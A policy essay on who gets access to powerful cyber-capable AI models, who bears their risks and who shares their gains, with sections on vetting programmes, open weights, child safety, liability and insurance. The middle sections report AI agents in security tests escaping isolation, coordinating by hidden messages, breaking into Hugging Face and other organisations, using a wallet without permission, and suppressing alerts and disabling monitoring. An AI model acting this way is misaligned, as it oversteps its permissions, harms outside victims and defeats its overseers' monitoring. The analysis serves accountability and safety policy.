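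Limits on how much people can use a model matter most for agents, which work through long tasks alone and use far more computing power than a chat. In April 2026 Anthropic set a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. By November it charged $8 and $40 for a newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A task in which the model reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would have cost $3,750 at the first price and $1,200 at the second. For a small charity with old software to check, that fall in price may help more than a place in a special programme, provided the charity is allowed to use the model.

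### Vetting: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. That ability can help defenders repair flaws, but it can also help attackers use the same flaws to break in. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected defenders first and would not release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

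Anthropic named eleven partners. Most were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorgan Chase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations because they build or maintain critical software. It offered the participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

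Anthropic chose the first group itself. The choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible quickly, since billions rely on software from Apple, Google and Microsoft. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and Anthropic did not publish criteria precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a similar company without such ties would have been given access.

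The defenders gained a great deal. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity within about six weeks. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Anthropic had promised in April to report on the lessons within 90 days, and this update came after 45. Anthropic gave totals and a few examples but withheld most details, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help attackers.

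Repairs were much slower when volunteers had to make them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some patches, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A head start protects the public only to the extent that maintainers repair flaws before attackers get a similar model.

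### Who was left out

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the public list. Indian payment companies, including Razorpay and Pine Labs, asked for access within ten days of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Germany's central bank called on the European Union to demand access. No European government had access by 4 May, when euro-area finance ministers met to discuss the model, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

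Britain's case shows that a company's informal assurance of access can be unreliable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe as saying on 16 April that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week". Three months later, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, only a very small number of banks in Britain had it, mainly the local operations of American lenders, and the big British banks had no date for access. Anthropic said in July that it had begun supplying a successor, Mythos 5, to organisations outside the United States.

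Anthropic was only partly responsible for the delay. In the spring it had proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House objected. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic disputed the second reason, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was using the model. From then on, a foreign bank's chances of getting access depended on both Anthropic and the American government, neither of which has any obligation to the bank's customers.

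The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, warned that giving many banks the model at once could endanger the financial system, because their security teams might not be able to handle all the findings. The open-source maintainers' experience lends this some support. But a bank that doesn't look for its flaws still has them, so FINMA's argument better supports admitting banks in stages, with help, than keeping them out. Restriction was also imperfect. The Next Web reported that unauthorised users gained access to the model soon after its limited launch.

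### How access widened

| 2026 | Who gained access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11 named partners and over 40 others | Use Mythos Preview directly to find and fix flaws |
| June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | The same, after meeting security requirements |
| June | The general public | Use Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with risky cyber work blocked |
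| August | Business customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product | Have Mythos 5 scan their own code and receive findings and suggested fixes |
| October | Security teams and individuals who pass a check | Use newer models with fewer blocks, at one of three levels |

Anthropic became more open about its standard in June. For most of the organisations it added that month, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also added industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water and health care. But it declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so nobody outside could check them against the standard. Judging organisations by how many people an attack could affect favours global suppliers over a town's water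 company with 20,000 customers and no security staff. The town may benefit when its suppliers fix their products, but not if the weakness is in a system that only the town uses.

At first, Anthropic restricted who could use the model. Later, with Fable, it let nearly everyone use the model but blocked particular abilities, except for nearly three weeks in June when a US government order took both versions off the market. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the August step on the grounds that most of the risk comes from users who can steer a model directly, so a customer who receives only a finished patch is much less dangerous. In the example of the 300 people, supplying only finished patches would let the professionals keep most of their gain while the third parties lose little. A company can't always find such an option, but it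 should look for one before debating whether to open or restrict access.

The October rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, divide applicants by how dangerous their work is. Defense Access covers tasks such as investigating intrusions and analysing malicious software, and is open to individuals who prove their identity and have a paid plan. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation practise attacks on systems they have permission to test, and requires evidence such as professional certificates. Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 who test power grids, payment networks and similar systems, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

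### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with two levels. According to OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with safeguards adjusted to their work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for cybersecurity. OpenAI considers applicants' identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and applicants' ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor resembles Anthropic's preference for organisations that many others depend on.

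In September OpenAI turned to smaller defenders with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which commits $1 billion in subsidised access to organisations with limited resources, including water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval. If Project Glasswing's first round tried to protect the largest number of people, this programme is closer to helping the worst-off defenders first. But it starts in the United States, and OpenAI said only that it intended to extend it to partner countries "in the coming weeks".

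OpenAI aims for the subsidy to be used up within six months, by early March 2027, so it is too early to judge the commitment. It specifies a sum, a date and a group of beneficiaries, but the sum is imprecise. OpenAI includes training, technical support and partnerships in the billion dollars in one sentence of its announcement, but describes the whole amount as subsidised access in another. OpenAI also sets the list price of that access, so the discount may cost it much less than a billion dollars. The number of utilities that joined and the number of flaws they repaired would be better measures than the dollar amount.

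OpenAI publishes figures of that kind for its open-source work. *Daybreak* reports that OpenAI and its partners identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and wrote 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. That is 69% of the patches and 24% of the issues. Comparing these rates with Anthropic's 14% would be unfair, because that figure covers only serious flaws and dates from the first weeks of its programme. OpenAI's figures do suggest that a tested patch helps a busy maintainer more than another bug report does.

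### Form, and the question of open weights

People can use a model through a chat window or connect it to other software through a programming interface. In both cases the model stays on computers that the company controls or supervises, so the company can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or close an account. It gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and modify it.

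The main argument for publishing weights is that restricting access concentrates power. Altman wrote in April 2026 that power will be held either by "a small handful of companies" or by people in a decentralised way, and that he much prefers the second. But people who use ChatGPT hold that power only as long as OpenAI lets them keep their accounts. The Mythos dispute strengthened the argument, because a company and a government decided between them which of the world's banks could use the best tool to look for their own flaws. British banks had to wait for access, which they would not have had to do if they had already downloaded the model. Open weights also let researchers study a model closely and let programmers in poorer countries adapt one without asking permission.

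The main reply is that a company can't take back weights it has released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, at little cost, and that even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. Licences don't prevent misuse either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, any attacker could have used the model while 86% of the serious open-source flaws it had reported were still unpatched.

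An invented example shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose that open weights would bring benefits worth 10 points a month for the next 24 months, and that there is a 10% chance that the model enables a disaster that does 1,000 points of harm. Publishing now is worth 240 − 100 = 140 points on average. If the company first spends six months on tests that would certainly reveal the danger, it loses 60 points of benefit but avoids the disaster, and the average rises to 0.9 × 180 = 162. Waiting is then better, even though publishing now also has a positive expected value. If the tests would catch only half of the dangerous models, the average falls to 0.95 × 180 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 121, and waiting is worse. The tests have to catch about 73% of dangerous models to justify the delay in this example. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a strong argument for waiting only if the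 company will learn something in the meantime.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach, in which developers decide how openly to release a model based on the evidence about its risks. A developer could publish the weights when it has credible evidence that the dangers are manageable, and would restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. The principle seems right, but developers have no common standard for applying it, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous.

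CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also objects that a company's restraint works only until open models catch up. It cites a leaderboard of users' preferences on which the best closed model leads by just 3.3%. Such a leaderboard is weak evidence of skill at breaking into computers, so the gap in that skill may be larger. Still, Anthropic itself expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Restricting access therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how much of that time they use. A restriction should also have an end date or a condition for lifting it, because a company that keeps restricting access after rivals have published something similar protects only its own position.

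### Sharing AI between countries

A vetting programme helps countries that already have security teams and good connections. Proposals for international benefit sharing aim to reach other countries too. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three approaches. A company or government could share the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing power, data and expertise. It could share access to finished systems through applications, programming interfaces or open weights. Or it could share the proceeds, for example through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global fund.

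Which of these a country needs depends on what it lacks. A clinic with internet access but little money could use a cheap subscription right away. A government that doesn't want its public services to depend on a foreign supplier needs computing power and trained staff, since access alone would deepen the dependence. Money is more flexible than either, but it doesn't give a country influence over how the technology develops.

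Dennis and colleagues also examine five objections: that markets will spread the benefits anyway, that the main players' interests conflict too much, that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities, that powerful states will put their own strategy first, and that those states could use sharing to pressure weaker ones. On the first, ChatGPT has since reached 1.2 billion users, which shows how far a free product can spread without any treaty, though Microsoft's figures suggest that markets alone were not closing the gap in 2025. The last two objections now look stronger. If Germany and Britain could not get a defensive tool for their banks when they wanted it, a poor country has reason to doubt any promise of access that another government can suspend.

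The danger of spreading harmful capabilities comes mostly from the strongest systems. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines sharing economic gains and transferring technology with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting at once with low-risk options, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure and for applications in health or farming. An AI company could do both without handing over a model that can attack a power grid and without waiting for governments to agree.

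### An access promise that a company can fail

Anthropic's verification programme already contains the beginnings of a testable commitment. Its target for answering an application is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and it has set none for Specialized Access. With the missing steps added, the second target might read as follows:

> From January 2027, Anthropic will decide at least 90% of complete applications for Red Team Access within 14 days. It will meet this target separately for organisations with fewer than 250 employees and for applicants from outside the United States. The head of the programme is responsible. An outside auditor will examine the application records and a random sample of decisions every quarter and publish the results. If either group falls below 90%, Anthropic will review that group's applications first until it has caught up.

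The separate counts matter because Anthropic could otherwise reach 90% by dealing quickly with large American companies. The auditor needs to check the decisions as well as the dates, since a hurried reviewer can meet any deadline by refusing everyone or by approving someone dangerous. The auditor should also count from an applicant's first attempt, because Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days and could otherwise reject a difficult application on the thirteenth day and restart the count when the applicant reapplied.

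Anthropic would almost certainly fail this test today. It acknowledges on its help page that Red Team reviews are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand, but doesn't say how much longer. It deserves some credit for publishing the target and admitting the delay, and applicants who qualify for the lower level, Defense Access, receive it while they wait. But a small testing firm can't do its main work with Defense Access, and its clients go untested in the meantime. Anthropic could shorten the queue without lowering its standards by hiring more reviewers, or by letting national cybersecurity agencies vouch for applicants in their own countries. The second option would also give those countries some say in who gets access.

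## Deciding who is protected and who bears the risks

People exposed to the risks of AI may not know that they are exposed, and they differ in how much say they had in the matter. Users chose a product and accepted its terms. Children use the same products but can't judge the risks or make a binding contract. Third parties, including anyone whose computers an AI agent might break into, neither made the system nor chose to use it.

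### Users

Users have the best protection because companies build their safeguards around the product. They give a public model standing instructions, filters that catch dangerous requests and software that monitors for misuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security test in which a model could be over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it when it had the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

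Users also notice many failures quickly. Complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o spread within days. Slower harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are harder to notice and may come to light only through a lawsuit. OpenAI's terms of use have long limited what it owes a user to the greater of $100 or a year's payments. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to deaths and injuries. Few people read the terms, so clicking "accept" is weak evidence that a user has agreed to a risk.

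### Children and the Character.AI bankruptcy

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers. In September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his death, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours of use and receive a warning if the system detects signs of serious distress. The controls help only if parents set them up and OpenAI knows which users are children, so the company also uses software to estimate users' ages.

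Such software mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children. Suppose a service has 20 million users and one in ten is a child. If the software recognises 95% of the children and mistakes 5% of the adults for children, 100,000 children get the adult version and 900,000 adults have to prove their age. A stricter setting would catch more children but also make more adults prove their age. A company that promises to protect children should publish both numbers, because people can't work them out from a claim of "95% accurate".

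Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, had more than 20 million monthly users. State attorneys general told a court that the company had marketed it as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families sued, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. In January 2026, it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the lawsuits on undisclosed terms.

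On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which halts most lawsuits against a business while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company named "potential litigation related liabilities" among its reasons. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. If that bid had been the only money available, creditors would have received less than 40 cents on the dollar on average. Families with unsettled claims would probably have received even less, because lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the case are paid first.

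The buyer in a bankruptcy sale normally takes the business free of old claims, so the app can keep running while injured families share whatever is left of the price. The attorneys general asked that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy. Such conditions would protect children in future, but compensating those already harmed would have required the company to set money aside while it was doing well. One dollar per monthly user would have raised about $20 million, as much as Disney first offered for the business.

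### What OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The test ran hundreds of copies of the models as agents, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and off the internet. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

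The agents got around both restrictions. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, took internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

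The test encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read that the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the intrusion into Hugging Face couldn't have raised their scores.

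The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with details that Not For Private Gain collected.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the security test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
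| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents regain access to the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents and then to Hugging Face |
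| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and reported the attack to the police. The company wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

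OpenAI took about eight weeks after its team's first observation to link the agents to Hugging Face. The company says its own alert started the investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, says OpenAI claimed that it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack first. A school or small charity, without Hugging Face's expertise, might never have found it.

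The people who investigated the crash in July didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI also had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

All of this happened in internal use, which means running a model inside the company for testing or work. A safety test applied only at release would have missed it, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that caused it. Third parties may face more danger before a release than after it, because companies remove safeguards to measure what a new model can do. OpenAI's safety framework covers internal use, so the gap was largely in how the company applied it.

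### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model, isolated its test systems more strictly and paused some training. It now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. The best new rule is that staff are expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses what happened in June, when the responders were unsure and let the test continue.

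These changes were costly, but OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, two days after saying that the run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Monitoring can't protect outsiders if the models can switch it off, so someone has to test the monitoring too.

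### Similar incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on even though it recognised that the target was real. A newer model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, though three incidents are too few to show that newer models are safer.

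Anthropic deserves credit for examining 141,006 test runs, which allowed it to find all three incidents within two days. It told the organisations three days later. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, also after a configuration error (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to raise concerns, including about how the company authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

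OpenAI kept finding more cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on a batch in September. By mid-October the company's public list had 19 entries, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one incident, a model bypassed a government website's controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. Both incidents happened in June, and OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but outsiders cannot reconcile them.

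A rise in disclosed incidents may mean that a company is getting more dangerous or that it has started looking for incidents. Outsiders would learn more from how many days the company takes to warn a victim after an intrusion and how often victims find out first.

### Repairs left to volunteers

AI companies can also create work for third parties while trying to help them. By May 2026, the maintainers of open-source software had patched only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them after scans with Mythos Preview. Many maintainers are unpaid. For each report, they have to understand the problem, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and distribute it.

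If the unchecked flaws were real as often as the checked ones, Mythos Preview had found about 5,600 real flaws. The $4 million Anthropic gave to open-source security groups would come to about $700 per flaw, which might pay a skilled programmer for a day.

Anthropic didn't create the flaws, and maintainers are better off knowing about them. But an obscure flaw does little harm while it is hard to find. AI companies have made such flaws easy for both attackers and defenders to find, so repairs that could once wait are now urgent. Large businesses that use the software for free also benefit from the repairs, so they should share the cost.

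The burden on maintainers shows when reported flaws pile up unrepaired, or when maintainers ask a company to slow its reporting, as some asked Anthropic. Sending fewer reports would ease their work but leave dangerous flaws open for longer. Companies would do better to promise to send a tested patch with every serious report and pay maintainers to review it. OpenAI already supplies patches in its Daybreak programme.

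### Imposing risk without consent

Nobody asked Hugging Face or the maintainers whether they accepted these risks. But a rule that requires everyone's consent would be impossible to follow. For example, one person could stop everyone from driving by objecting to the risk. A rule that accepts any risk whenever total benefits exceed total harms would let a company place any burden on a few people as long as enough others gained.

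The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a middle way in 1972. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, so the ordinary risk of driving is not unfair to any of them. But someone who creates a much greater risk for others than they create for him should pay for the injuries. By this standard, OpenAI owed Hugging Face compensation even if its engineers had been careful, because it was running hundreds of hacking agents that might break into Hugging Face, which posed no similar risk to OpenAI.

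The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. OpenAI could argue that its tests meet this condition, because companies need them to decide which safeguards a public model requires, and everyone with a computer benefits from those safeguards. This is a good reason to allow the tests, but it does little to justify making whichever company the agents happen to attack bear the costs, since everyone benefits.

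When money can repair a harm, requiring the company to pay for it gives the company a reason to prevent it and leaves the victim less badly off.

### What victims can claim today

Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He asked OpenAI to publish full logs of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million in computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. At the end of July it was still unclear whether OpenAI would pay, according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). Novak understood Delangue to be hinting that his company was too small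 to fight the leading AI companies in court. Most third parties would be in a weaker position than Hugging Face, which can at least embarrass OpenAI in public.

A victim who does sue will usually have to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care and this caused a foreseeable harm. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), from the law firm Clyde & Co, predicts that responsibility will stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system, even when it acts on its own. Fortune (2026) also says the maker could be liable. OpenAI might try to reduce the damages by pointing out that the agents used Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online. Computer-crime laws are less certain to apply, because no person directed the attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that the next company will find it harder to call such an incident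 unforeseeable.

### Harms larger than the company

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the company can pay at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost is only $100 million. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $900 million.

Now suppose the company could remove the danger completely with a safeguard costing $0.3 billion. The safeguard would save society $1 billion, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the company only $0.1 billion, so a board that considered only money would refuse. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Stockholders have even less reason to worry about extreme losses, because they can't lose more than they invested.

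Insurance can close part of the gap. If the law required the company to carry $50 billion of cover, a fair premium would be 1% of that, or $0.5 billion. With the $0.1 billion it already risks, the company would face $0.6 billion in expected costs. An insurer that could verify the safeguard would stop charging the premium, so the company would save $0.6 billion by spending $0.3 billion. But if the insurer couldn't verify it, the premium would stay the same and the company would again save only $0.1 billion. Compulsory insurance therefore improves safety only if insurers can verify the safeguards. Even then, victims of a $100 billion disaster would be left with $40 billion in uncompensated losses.

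Actual cover is much smaller. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another of its sources put the amount far lower. The higher figure is 0.3% of the harm in the example. Several American insurers asked regulators that autumn for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Clyde & Co also asks whether insurers will treat a break-in by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event. If they do, the victim's own policy may pay, and the AI company will bear the cost only if the victim's insurer sues the company.

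### Proposals, and what critics say about them

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help a family whose child was harmed by a chatbot. It would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals, not companies, can claim. In the United States, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would similarly treat AI systems as products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they publish details of how their models work.

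In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil went further, proposing that developers of advanced AI pay for certain harms even if they were careful, and that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to account for disasters too large for anyone to pay for. In the example, the missing amount is $0.9 billion. If the same model has a 10% chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million in harm, the court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages for that accident. That is 180 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Weil's reasoning is sound, but American law would have to change a lot before courts could apply it in full.

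Also in 2024, Cristian Trout recommended insuring AI companies the way the United States insures nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator has to buy insurance, and all of them contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. Together they can supply roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI companies a financial reason to watch one another's testing. Critics of the nuclear scheme object that it caps the industry's liability, which is in effect a subsidy. A cap for AI companies would have the same effect, so it would have to rise as models became more capable.

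Opponents of stricter liability argue that it would ruin small developers and drive research abroad. The first concern is reasonable, and lawmakers could address it by basing compulsory insurance on a model's dangerous abilities, so that a start-up with a harmless product pays little. The second is harder for a single country to address, though a government can require foreign companies to carry the same insurance if they want to sell there.

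Insurers say, with some justification, that they have too little experience with AI to set a price. They also had little experience with nuclear reactors in 1957, which is one reason the government initially provided part of the coverage. The incidents of 2026 can give insurers some data if companies share it.

The most serious objection to liability is that it gives companies a reason to keep quiet about intrusions. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic exposed itself to possible claims by looking for them and reporting what it found. A rule that punishes honest companies but misses careless ones would make everybody less safe. The law should therefore make a company pay much more for an intrusion it hid or didn't look for than for one it promptly reported.

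### A promise to third parties that a company can fail

OpenAI could make such a promise without waiting for a new law:

From March 2027, if one of OpenAI's models enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, OpenAI will tell that organisation within 72 hours of finding out. OpenAI will pay the organisation's reasonable investigation and repair costs within 90 days of receiving its accounts, whether or not OpenAI was careless. A $1 billion trust, protected from OpenAI's creditors, will fund these payments. OpenAI's head of security is responsible. Every quarter, an outside auditor will check the payments, stage 20 mock escapes during internal tests, and publish the results. If OpenAI pays late or misses more than one mock escape, it will stop testing its most capable models with reduced safeguards until the auditor is satisfied.

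OpenAI would have met the 72-hour deadline in July, since it warned Hugging Face within two days of the alert. But because the deadline starts only when the company finds out about an escape, a company could avoid missing it by not looking for escapes. The mock escapes are meant to catch this by testing whether the company detects them. If OpenAI detected only 80% of escapes, it would still pass by luck in about 7% of quarters. If it detected 95%, it would fail in about 25% of quarters, and it would need to detect about 99% to pass almost every time.

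The trust keeps the money available if OpenAI ends up like Character.AI. The auditor should also set an hourly rate for volunteers' work, because an open-source maintainer who spends a weekend fixing damage caused by an AI agent has no invoices to show.

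## Deciding who pays and who shares the gains

Compensation for accidents covers people's losses, but it doesn't determine who should share in an AI company's success. By default, the profits go to stockholders. Free accounts and low prices pass some of the gains on to users, but people who never use the product get a share only if someone transfers money or stock to them. There are six main ways to do this.

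| Way of sharing | Who controls the money | When it is paid | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped returns (OpenAI, 2019–2025) | The nonprofit | After investors reach their cap | Yes: OpenAI removed the cap in 2025 |
| A charity's shareholding (OpenAI Foundation) | The charity's board | When the charity sells shares or receives dividends, and makes grants | Not by the company, because the shares belong to the charity |
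| A company-controlled fund (Anthropic) | The company's board | When the board decides | The published terms don't rule it out |
| Founders' pledges (Anthropic) | Each founder | When the founder chooses | Usually, until the founder hands over the gift |
| A promised share of very large profits (the Windfall Clause) | Whoever the contract names | In years of enormous profit | Only by breaking or renegotiating the contract |
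| A public fund or tax | The government | On the dates set by law | Not by the company, but lawmakers can repeal it |

### OpenAI's cap and the shareholding that replaced it

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. Press reports in 2023 said OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it about every four years. Since the restructuring, the nonprofit has held its 26% stake instead of a claim on returns above the cap.

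Whether the public gained from this exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Let *V* be everything the company ever pays to its owners, and *C* the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing until *V* exceeded *C*, and *V* − *C* after that. With the shareholding, it receives 0.26*V*, which is more than it would have received under the cap unless *V* exceeds about 1.35*C*.

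OpenAI never published *C*, but suppose it was $2 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the cap and $260 billion from its shares. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $8 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from its shares. The cap was therefore worth most in the future that OpenAI's mission is about, in which AI does most of the valuable work and its owners become immensely rich. The additional shares promised to the nonprofit if the stock rises tenfold would make up for some of the loss of the cap. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that the shareholding also lets the nonprofit begin spending sooner.

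The Foundation has plenty to spend. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to its tax filing, described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion.
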